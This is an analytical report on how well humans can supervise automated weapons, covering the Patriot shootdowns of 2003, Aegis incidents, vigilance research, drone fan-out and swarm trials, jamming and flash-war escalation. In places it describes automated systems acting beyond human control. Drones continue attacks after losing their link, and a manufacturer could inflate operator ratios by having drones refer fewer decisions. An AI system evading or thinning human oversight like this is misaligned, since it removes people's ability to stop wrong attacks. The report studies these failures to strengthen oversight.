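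Software could help reviewers challenge targets. After Minab, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and Zee News reports that it has already found some anomalies. Checking every target against public maps would take little effort and would give reviewers a source independent of the military database. But if Cohen's sources are right, the commanders who approved the Minab strike had bypassed similar warnings, so a new alert would help only if somebody had the authority to hold a strike until an analyst had dealt with it.

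Written US doctrine is moving towards less human approval. The Pentagon revised its targeting manual in April 2026, two months after the strike. The new version warns against over-reliance on AI output, but according to NDTV it also envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", because future wars may be too fast for a person to start each action.

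## Watching and stopping weapons that fire on their own

A person who monitors a weapon instead of approving each attack can control it only by stopping attacks. While the weapon detects, tracks and fires, the person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to stop the attack and give the command. In air defence, where armed forces have the most experience with such weapons, the person often has less than a minute to do all this.

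### Twenty-five seconds

Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 15 km away, flying towards it at 300 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds. If the software needs 15 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach the missile, 25 seconds remain for the person. In general:

time for the person = distance ÷ speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

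The figures are illustrative, though the speed is about right for an anti-ship missile that stays below the speed of sound. Small changes use up the margin quickly:

| Situation | Seconds until arrival | Seconds left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 | 25 |
| The same, keeping 13 seconds for a second shot | 50 | 12 |
| Radar first sees the missile at 10 km | 33 | 8 |
| Missile flies twice as fast | 25 | 0 |

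The supervisor gets the 25 seconds only if the weapon waits until the last moment to fire. If it fires as soon as it has a track, the supervisor gets the 15 seconds of tracking, when information about the target is poorest, and perhaps part of the interceptor's flight. Patriot crews can abort a missile in the air, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems.

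If a human supervisor takes an average of 5 seconds to notice a problem, 10 to understand it, 5 to decide and 3 to act, a veto takes 23 seconds on average. If that total is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, about a third of vetoes come too late when 25 seconds are available, and nearly all do when only 12 are.

The supervisor also has to be fairly sure before vetoing a shot, because a mistaken veto lets a real missile through, possibly to the supervisor's own ship. A supervisor who is still unsure when the time runs out has in effect approved the shot.

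### Why watching is hard

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step a second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened about 12 times every half hour. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed roughly 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

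An air-defence crew can go weeks without seeing a threat, whereas Mackworth's volunteers saw a double jump every few minutes. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further problem in industrial plants in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But that person loses the skill because they no longer do the task every day, and failures tend to come in unusual conditions, which call for more skill than normal operation. A more reliable machine gives its supervisor less practice, so Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may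 need the most spending on training. She also noted that when a computer decides faster than a person or weighs more information, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Patriot crews got very little practice in the Iraq war of 2003. About 60 Patriot batteries took part and made 11 engagements in total, counting the two against friendly aircraft, so at least about 50 batteries never fired.

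Simulators help, but Hawley doubts they can fully replace experience, because it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they would need to step in. Routine Army postings also move Patriot crews to other jobs before they become really proficient. Some organisations do stay alert for years, and Hawley names air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. But air traffic controllers give instructions all day, which keeps them practised in a way that watching a machine control the traffic would not.

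### How Patriot shot down two friendly jets

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies at that height, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower, among friendly jets and airliners. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, operators were advised not to use automatic mode.

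That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot crews had to shoot at Iraqi Scud missiles. Engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to control each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley writes that the apparent success made the Army complacent. It came to rely on automatic mode while reducing its crews' experience and training. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about this, but it had no effect.

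On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The object was a British Tornado jet. According to the Royal Air Force inquiry, the crew's only quick check was an electronic identification query, which the aircraft did not answer, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery. Their training had focused on recognising threats and covered little about false alarms. They fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

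Both things the crew could see wrongly suggested an enemy. More time would have helped only if they had used it to ask someone with better information.

After that, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had batteries leave the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire. On April 2, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who oversaw several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Since there was no ballistic missile, the interceptor's seeker locked onto a nearby US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

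Under the standby arrangement, the battalion in effect approved firing, but it did so through a routine order that didn't sound like permission to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, in its view, there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He doubts the launch crew even knew they had engaged an F-18.

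The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. The equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence units shared too little information, which left a battery "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews whom the Army had trained to trust the software, an approach that suited heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly. In a third incident, a US fighter attacked a Patriot radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter first.

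Real targets were also rare. The board counted nine enemy missiles to engage, compared with some 41,000 coalition sorties, and estimated that Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The two wrong engagements still made up 18 percent of everything Patriot engaged.

The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. The Army added checks to the chain of decisions and now teaches crews to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. Rules had required "positive human control" of such systems for about 20 years without clearly defining it. In his experience,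 developers and users said they met the requirement even with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

Human supervision is hard to improve after the weapon is in service. In automatic mode, Patriot gives operators few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from ARI, a US group that campaigns on AI policy, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded. It proposes that the military certify designs before awarding contracts. Hawley's account supports the first claim, as most serious evaluation of Patriot's successors came so late that there was rarely time or money to redesign anything.

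### When people control the firing

Removing automatic mode would not have prevented every such error. On July 3, 1988, the USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. The ship's Aegis combat system can fire automatically, but people controlled the firing in this case. The captain had a little under four minutes between first learning of the possible threat and deciding to shoot.

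That is about nine times the 25 seconds in the example above. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. An operator had also reported a military identification signal, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The aircraft did not reply to radio warnings. The crew already expected an attack and interpreted each report to fit that expectation, and during the extra minutes they received more reports of the same kind.

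Something similar happened in the Red Sea early on December 22, 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. One missile hit the first jet, whose crew ejected, and the other missed the second jet by one or two plane lengths. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthis. The captain decided to shoot, and the Navy's investigators judged that decision wrong given the information available.

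Much of the ship's equipment was failing. Its identification system had intermittent faults that the people on watch did not know about, and its data link had dropped out repeatedly. The crew had reduced radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and they believed all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group, so the crews had had little chance to practise together.

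Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that people elsewhere did notice. The carrier group's lawyer saw signs that the supposed missile was friendly, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The information needed for a veto had arrived, but for almost five minutes after the first report, neither the battle watch captain nor anyone else with the authority gave an order to hold or cease fire.

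These two cases show that controlling the trigger is little help to a crew that is wrong about what it is shooting at, but not that people do worse than Patriot's automatic mode. In both the Tornado and *Gettysburg* cases, the crew was wrong partly because identification equipment had failed. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and found that the identification problem affected other ships too.

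### Friendly fire in the Gulf in 2026

The war with Iran has brought more friendly fire, but little is publicly known about automation's role in it. Late on March 1, US time, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. In the statement included in Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, US Central Command called the shootdowns a mistake but did not say which weapon fired or whether a person approved the shots.

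On March 9, 2026, an explosion in Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged homes. Bahrain and the United States blamed an Iranian drone. Later that month, *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, 2026) concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that the interceptor involved came from a US-operated Patriot battery, and that its explosion at low altitude caused most of the damage. Bahrain then acknowledged that a Patriot was involved, but said it had hit an Iranian drone in the air and saved lives. Military Times' *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026) notes that neither government has produced evidence of the drone. The battery's operating mode is also not public.

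In a video that Lewis and colleagues examined, one interceptor flew much lower than the one before it, over houses. If the analysis is right, a supervisor deciding whether that shot was worth taking needed to know more than whether the target was hostile.

The latest case is an F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4. The pilot survived. Stephen N R, in *Iranian missile or friendly fire?*, cites a report that a preliminary US review suggested another American fighter may have shot it down. But The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter jet* says only that friendly fire is being investigated as a possibility, and Central Command had not announced a finding by December 6. An unnamed US official quoted in IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) said that such near misses are common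 in the strait. Pilots have to fly close to drones and missiles to shoot them down, which makes it "hard to tell what's what".

None of these incidents is useful evidence for or against automatic fire yet. They would be if investigators published which mode the weapon was in, what its screen showed and how long the operators had to act.

### Has air defence lowered the standard?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued in 2021 that such weapons had already made human control less meaningful. Bode develops this argument in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025). States say in public that humans must control the use of force, but rarely say how much control is enough. At least 89 states operate air-defence systems, many of which have had automated functions for decades. By designing and using weapons that leave operators a few seconds to act, states have come to treat that amount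 of control as acceptable, though no treaty has set that standard.

Bode describes three difficulties for operators. They sit idle and then suddenly have too much to do, so they lose track of the situation. The systems are so complex that operators may misunderstand what the systems are doing. Operators also often have only a couple of seconds to authorise or stop an attack. Bode bases this argument partly on five disasters, including the *Vincennes* and the two Patriot shootdowns.

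Hawley's "warm body" remark suggests that armed forces do accept minimal supervision. The evidence that supervision fails is weaker, because five disasters selected because something went wrong can't show how often that happens. The *Vincennes* captain also had minutes to decide and chose to fire, and the causes there had as much to do with stress and bad reports as with automation.

Defenders of automatic air defence reply that it saves lives in a narrow setting. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Three airmen died in the two shootdowns. One missile hitting a crowded camp could easily have killed more than that, though nobody knows how many people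 the nine would have killed.

Hawley, for all his pessimism, accepts high automation against a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once and could overwhelm people who insisted on checking each shot. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission for every engagement, even in self-defence. Iraq happened to have no ballistic missiles left to fire, but Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight because such missiles often leave too little time to ask.

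A sensible rule might keep the benefit by allowing automatic fire against ballistic missiles and requiring approval for everything else, but any rule based on target type is only as reliable as the system's classification. This one wouldn't have saved the F-18, because the system had reported a ballistic missile.

The reply justifies thin supervision of a gun at sea, or of a battery facing a salvo of ballistic missiles. It doesn't justify the same supervision of a drone over a town, where there is often time to wait and most of what is below is not a target. Bode worries that the standard will spread anyway, and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to attack) are one place it may appear. Bode notes that most makers say an operator is in or on the loop, though many also allude to attacks without human intervention. Before the UN report on Libya, for instance, STM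 had advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes".

### When the link fails

A Patriot crew sits beside its battery, but a drone's supervisor may be many kilometres away and depends on a radio link to receive video and send commands. Video needs much more bandwidth than a short abort message, so weak jamming may cut off the video first. The supervisor could then still stop the attack, but would have no new information for deciding whether to. Stronger jamming blocks the abort message too.

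Suppose a supervisor notices three in four wrong attacks and acts in time to stop two-thirds of those, which is half of all wrong attacks. If jamming also cuts the link on half the flights, and is equally likely whether the attack is right or wrong, the supervisor stops only a quarter. The maker could still truthfully say that the drone has an operator on the loop.

If a weapon needs an operator's approval to attack, jamming that cuts the link before the operator approves prevents the attack. An army whose drones keep losing their links therefore has a strong reason to stop requiring approval in the last part of the flight. One expert told UNN that when jamming cuts contact, an onboard system can take over and continue its programmed task.

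Designers have to decide what a drone does when its link to the operator fails. It could break off its attack, which keeps the human check but lets anyone with a jammer defeat the drone. It could continue to the target its operator chose. Or it could search for a new target, which would make it an autonomous weapon from that moment.

Most documented Ukrainian systems continue on their own to a target that an operator has already chosen. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist writing in Salon, describes a strike in November 2025 in which a drone lost its link and guided itself into the target its operator had selected, probably a Russian tank. Another Ukrainian module guides a drone over the last 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 km an hour. A tank crew can't do much in that time, but a bus could pull up next to the tank, and nobody can stop the dive if the link has gone.

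Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, left somewhat more of the targeting to the drones. Just Security reports that operators selected groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could identify and prioritise targets with their own cameras and continue after losing the signal. Airfields suit this fairly well, since parked aircraft are large and few civilians walk among them.

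Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, told UNN that its systems can recognise a target and make the final approach after a long loss of communication. She also said that a human should make the final decision. Both are possible only if the human decides before the link fails. The longer the drone then flies alone, the more outdated the information behind that decision becomes.

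There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. McAuliffe reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the Ukrainian minister behind the points scheme, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used such a drone in Crimea, with no radio link to a pilot, but had not mass-produced it. Fedorov did not say when the strikes took place. There were also reports that fully autonomous quadcopters killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years ago, but according to other reports the drones were preprogrammed, so they may not have chosen their targets.

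McAuliffe also says that in the July strike on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, human operators chose the station as the target area and the software picked only the final aim point. If so, a person made the main decision to attack a civilian site, and even a perfectly reliable link might not have saved the three people who died.

The best-known Russian case is the V2U, a drone fielded in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts who took apart recovered drones found a small Nvidia computer that could run target-recognition software. In variants recovered late that year, they no longer found the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator was in control. Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but the hardware is fairly good evidence. If a drone has no radio link, an operator cannot veto its attack.

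The hardware is weaker evidence that the V2U selects its own targets. McAuliffe says the drone's systems are configured to do so, but the same computer could be steering by landmarks to a place somebody chose before launch. To tell the two apart, investigators would need the drone's target profile and mission data, or several strikes that only make sense if the drone was choosing its targets. Nobody has published a reliable count of drones that select their own targets, though McAuliffe says drones with autonomous functions seem to be a small share of the millions used in the war.

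Both countries' stated positions are hard to meet without a link to the weapon. Russian officials describe human control as the ability to alter a weapon, deactivate it or limit what it may attack. If a V2U has no radio, nobody can alter or deactivate it after launch. Ukraine's Defence Ministry requires humans to verify targets in the "final stages of interception", which a pilot with a jammed link cannot do.

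## One supervisor for many weapons

Ukraine uses three to six people per drone. Armed forces would like to reverse that ratio, because trained people are scarcer than drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that the American arms company Northrop Grumman built to let one soldier control more than 150 machines instead of one. Whether one person can run that many depends on how often each machine needs attention and for how long.

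### Fan-out

The computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can run the fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. Each robot takes up a fixed share of the person's attention, and fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into a whole:

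fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of an operator's attention. While it flies alone, the operator can attend to three others, so the fan-out is 4.

This assumes that each drone needs help at the exact moment when the operator finishes with the previous one. In practice, two drones may need help at once, or one may need help without the operator noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add the time that a drone spends waiting:

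fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of 10 seconds, the fan-out drops from 4 to 3. Even three of these drones may be too many, because they would keep an operator busy 75 percent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time.

They also ran an experiment in which 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person used one of four versions of the software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Waiting cut the predicted fan-out by 36 percent with the most automated version and by up to 67 percent with the others. Most of the waiting happened because operators hadn't noticed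 a problem. The operators who struggled most had software that warned them of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimate how many robots a person can run. The number depends partly on how long the operator thinks a robot can manage alone, and it falls as that estimate becomes less accurate. The number also seems to vary by task. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the equation on simulated robots, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that adding robots brought little benefit beyond about eight, though the later paper also found tasks with no such plateau.

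For weapons, neglect time is the hard part to measure. A robot stuck behind a tree has stopped moving, which software can detect. A drone about to attack a tractor may be flying perfectly, so nothing on the screen shows that its neglect time has run out. Fan-out is also easy to inflate. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without making it any better. Similarly, a manufacturer whose customer wants one operator per hundred drones could reach that ratio by programming the drones to refer fewer decisions to the operator. This would be another example of Goodhart's law, since the ratio would improve while supervision got worse.

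### Six seconds per decision

Suppose 100 drones search a district, and each asks its supervisor for a decision once every ten minutes. The supervisor then has 100 decisions to make in 600 seconds, or 6 seconds for each:

seconds per decision = seconds between one drone's requests ÷ number of drones

Even that assumes evenly spaced requests. If they come at random and each takes 5 seconds to answer, the supervisor is busy 83 percent of the time, and a drone waits about 12 seconds on average before the supervisor looks at its request. Drones that take off together also tend to arrive together. If 20 of them find something in the same minute, the supervisor has an average of 3 seconds for each request.

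The table shows how many supervisors are needed as the time per decision increases. It assumes that supervisors never rest and that requests arrive evenly, so the real numbers would be higher.

| Time spent on each decision | Drones per supervisor | Supervisors for 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 100 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 30 | 4 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 50 |

Five minutes is a reasonable time for checking a target against a second source. Fifty supervisors for 100 drones would be far fewer people than Ukraine uses today, but far more than one person per swarm. The drones could also request decisions less often. But for one supervisor to spend five minutes on every decision, each drone would have to wait more than eight hours between requests, and small drones often have batteries that last less than half an hour.

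### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest public trials of one person directing a swarm were part of DARPA's OFFSET programme. Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, built swarms of small drones and wheeled robots and tested them in mock towns on US military bases. At the final exercise, in November 2021, one user controlled 174 of Northrop Grumman's vehicles, according to Taranta and colleagues.

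The Raytheon team measured its commanders' workload, and *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the robots, and did not steer them. The team wrote a plan before each mission. The commander started the plan's phases by pressing virtual buttons, then added orders, such as to survey a particular building, and usually let the software choose which robots to send. Adams compares these orders to the plays a quarterback calls in American football (*How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Oregon State University).

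Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software turned the readings into a workload estimate every five seconds. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3 percent, were above the threshold for overload, and these came in bursts. On the day important visitors came to watch, the commander sent out 74 vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and 16 percent of the estimates from that period showed overload. The longest period of overload lasted just over four minutes and came the next day, when the communications network kept failing.

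Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. Because of rain, four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles, and part of the swarm was simulated on most other days. The team couldn't fit an eye tracker into the headset, so it estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. That is a serious gap, because the job is largely watching. Other people changed the batteries and monitored safety. Still, only 3 percent of the workload estimates were above the threshold, so a well-trained person can probably direct about a hundred robots through a planned mission.

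But nobody in these trials had to judge a target. Printed tags with coded patterns represented enemy fighters, non-combatants and other objects. A robot's camera read each tag, and software looked up what it meant. Adams and colleagues say that a system that had to recognise real objects would make more errors, which could increase the commander's workload. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. The commander of an armed version of this swarm would therefore have had very little information for judging an attack.

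### Directing a swarm and judging its attacks

An order to search a district is one decision, whether ten drones carry it out or a hundred. Taranta and colleagues discuss this as command complexity, which is how fast the operator's effort grows as robots are added. Effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if each one needs its own commands, but it can stay almost constant if the operator gives orders to the whole swarm.

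The work of judging attacks can't be reduced in the same way, because whether an attack is lawful often depends on the particular target. There may be an ambulance behind one truck, or one soldier may be trying to surrender, and the supervisor can't learn this by checking a different target. If a swarm flags 67 objects in a town, somebody has to make 67 judgments, even if a single order launched the whole swarm.

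A supervisor can reasonably approve many attacks with one judgment when the facts that matter are the same for every target. For example, someone who has checked that an airfield is military and that no civilians are near the parked bombers can approve attacks on all the bombers together. Targets in a town seldom share the relevant facts in this way.

The OFFSET commanders' accounts fit this distinction. They found that ready-made plans added little work, while picking individual vehicles for a task was tedious and led to mistakes. One commander felt "red lined" when doing this continuously. The same commander reported high anxiety at the start of a mission, despite having little to do then, because one wrong signal could have very bad consequences. In an armed swarm, that signal could be the main human decision behind a hundred attacks, and control would then depend mostly on the limits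 written into the plan.

Adams told Oregon State University that one person can supervise so many vehicles if the vehicles can handle unexpected events themselves and need a human less often than every ten minutes. If a person had to approve each attack, the vehicles would no longer meet that condition. The OFFSET result therefore doesn't show that one person could approve a swarm's attacks, and the 6-second calculation suggests that one person couldn't do it properly.

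*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can monitor a swarm as its size changes. In the experiments, 34 people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy hardly changed when the swarm grew or shrank by a few drones from one clip to the next, but when it grew by eight or more, accuracy fell and several participants described feeling stressed or panicked. After a small reduction, people still reported a higher workload than when the swarm had stayed at that size.

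In combat, a swarm can change size suddenly when drones are shot down or reinforcements arrive. Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this kind of monitoring, leaving the operator to assign tasks and deal with new problems. That would help with missing drones more than with wrong attacks, because software that could reliably recognise a wrong attack could have prevented it. *From One to Many* (2024) also found that a task seemed harder and people's emotional arousal rose as the number of active robots increased.

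### When two swarms meet

A supervisor may understand one swarm well and still be unable to predict what happens when it meets another. Paul Scharre, the security analyst who helped define meaningful human control, compares this to the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 percent, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. US regulators traced the crash partly to a program selling a large number of futures contracts. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster still.

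Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which opposing weapons react to each other faster than people can step in. Suppose army A's drones answer every shot with 1.5 shots on average, and army B's drones answer every shot with 0.8. Each full round multiplies the shooting by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so after ten rounds it has grown about sixfold, even though B's engineers may think their system calms things down. At ten seconds a round, this takes less than two minutes. If B's drones had answered each shot with 0.6 shots, the multiplier would be 0.9 and the shooting would die out.

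Neither army can calculate the multiplier from its own half of the loop. Traders have the same problem, but armies have stronger reasons to keep their software secret. B's supervisor could break the loop by ordering B's drones to stop firing, but B's forces would then lose the drones' protection while A's drones were still attacking.

The comparison has limits. Trading programs can act thousands of times a second at almost no cost, whereas drones have to fly to their targets and run out of ammunition. Shooting down a missile doesn't hurt anyone on the other side, so two sides using purely defensive systems have little to retaliate for. In a war that has already started, a few extra minutes of shooting may change little. The danger is greater in a standoff, for example when two navies' drones patrol the same strait and neither government wants a war.

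Escalation between autonomous weapons would be harder to stop and reverse than a market crash. In 2010 an automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange helped to end the flash crash, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. No one has the authority to pause two hostile armies, and a strike can't be cancelled. There is no publicly known case of a flash war, in which autonomous weapons escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. The argument that one could happen rests on how these systems might interact and on what has happened in markets.

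OFFSET came close to testing how two swarms interact. In its last shifts, both teams operated in the mock town at the same time, but DARPA gave each team its own half, and one commander recalled that they "largely ignored" the other swarm. Adams and colleagues expect that mixing the swarms would have increased the commanders' workload. Taranta and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which two drone swarms fought each other. The same research effort had created both swarms, so we could learn little from it about meeting an opponent whose software is unknown.

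### One error across a whole fleet

Shared software can cause many wrong attacks at once, even without an opponent. Suppose 100 people and 100 drones each come across a van of an unfamiliar type, and each has a 1 percent chance of mistaking it for a missile launcher. Each group makes one mistake on average. If the people's mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more mistakes is below one in a million. If the drones all run the same software and see their vans in the same way, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 attack.

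Ordinary computers have already failed in this way. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft.

OFFSET had a smaller failure of this type. On a day with gusts of 28 miles an hour, 3DR Solo drones, one of several models in the swarm, began falling almost as soon as the mission started. Adams and colleagues think the wind probably tilted them beyond a preset limit, after which they stopped correcting their flight, though they also consider a sensor setting or a hardware fault possible. The commander's display wasn't updating at the time, and the commander first tried to call the Solos back six minutes after the launch.

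A single supervisor who sees the whole swarm may notice that ten drones have all picked out the same type of van, while ten separate pilots would each see only one van. But the supervisor then needs a command that stops the entire swarm and a link that delivers it, and drones already diving may hit before the order arrives.

Engineers can also reduce the risk beforehand by sending each update to a few drones first, or by requiring two recognition programs trained on different images to agree before an attack. But waiting to see how an update performs gives up some of the speed that makes software updates attractive in a war.

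### The planned scale

On September 30, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed forces. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would join 11 existing combatant commands, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 fiscal year, up from $226 million. Congress decides how much the group gets.

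The command doesn't exist yet. According to National Law Review, the president could create it under existing law, but its commander would need Senate confirmation, and some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with its own budget line and authority over operational testing. The Army has already ordered faster work on autonomous artillery and other fires, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems, to be fielded by fiscal year 2028.

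Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, and that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7. The milestones also include directions to the services on robotics careers, but Vincent reports no target for how many machines each operator may supervise.

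That ratio would determine much of what supervision can achieve. If the United States had 10,000 drones in the air, each needing one decision every ten minutes, it would need about 330 supervisors if each decision took 20 seconds and 5,000 if each took five minutes. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means its weapons should cost less than what they destroy or force the enemy to spend. Extra supervisors make that harder because they add to the cost of using the weapons.

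## Control through limits set before launch

An army that can't spare fifty supervisors for a hundred drones, or can't keep a radio link to them, can decide before launch what they may attack, where, for how long and in what surroundings, and then leave them to work within those limits. Nobody has to react in seconds, and jamming can't undo decisions already made. But people have to judge the attack before they know what it will hit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) says in its position on autonomous weapons that the user doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

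The most detailed account of such limits is *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. It divides human control into limits on the weapon, control over its surroundings, and supervision during the attack. Commanders and designers can settle most of the first two before launch.

### What people can fix in advance

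Limits on the type of target work best for objects that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles, because these are very unlikely to become civilian while the weapon is in flight. A bridge is a lawful target only while destroying it brings a military advantage, so it can stop being one after launch. Vehicles that both soldiers and civilians drive are a poor choice of target unless someone can keep all the civilian ones out of the area. People are the hardest case, because a soldier can surrender in a moment without looking any different to a heat sensor. Boulanin and colleagues think weapons aimed at people will probably always need a human to supervise or directly control them.

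Designers can also program a list of places the weapon must not strike, such as schools and hospitals. This safeguard depends on an accurate map. At Minab, the targeting database still listed the school as part of a military site.

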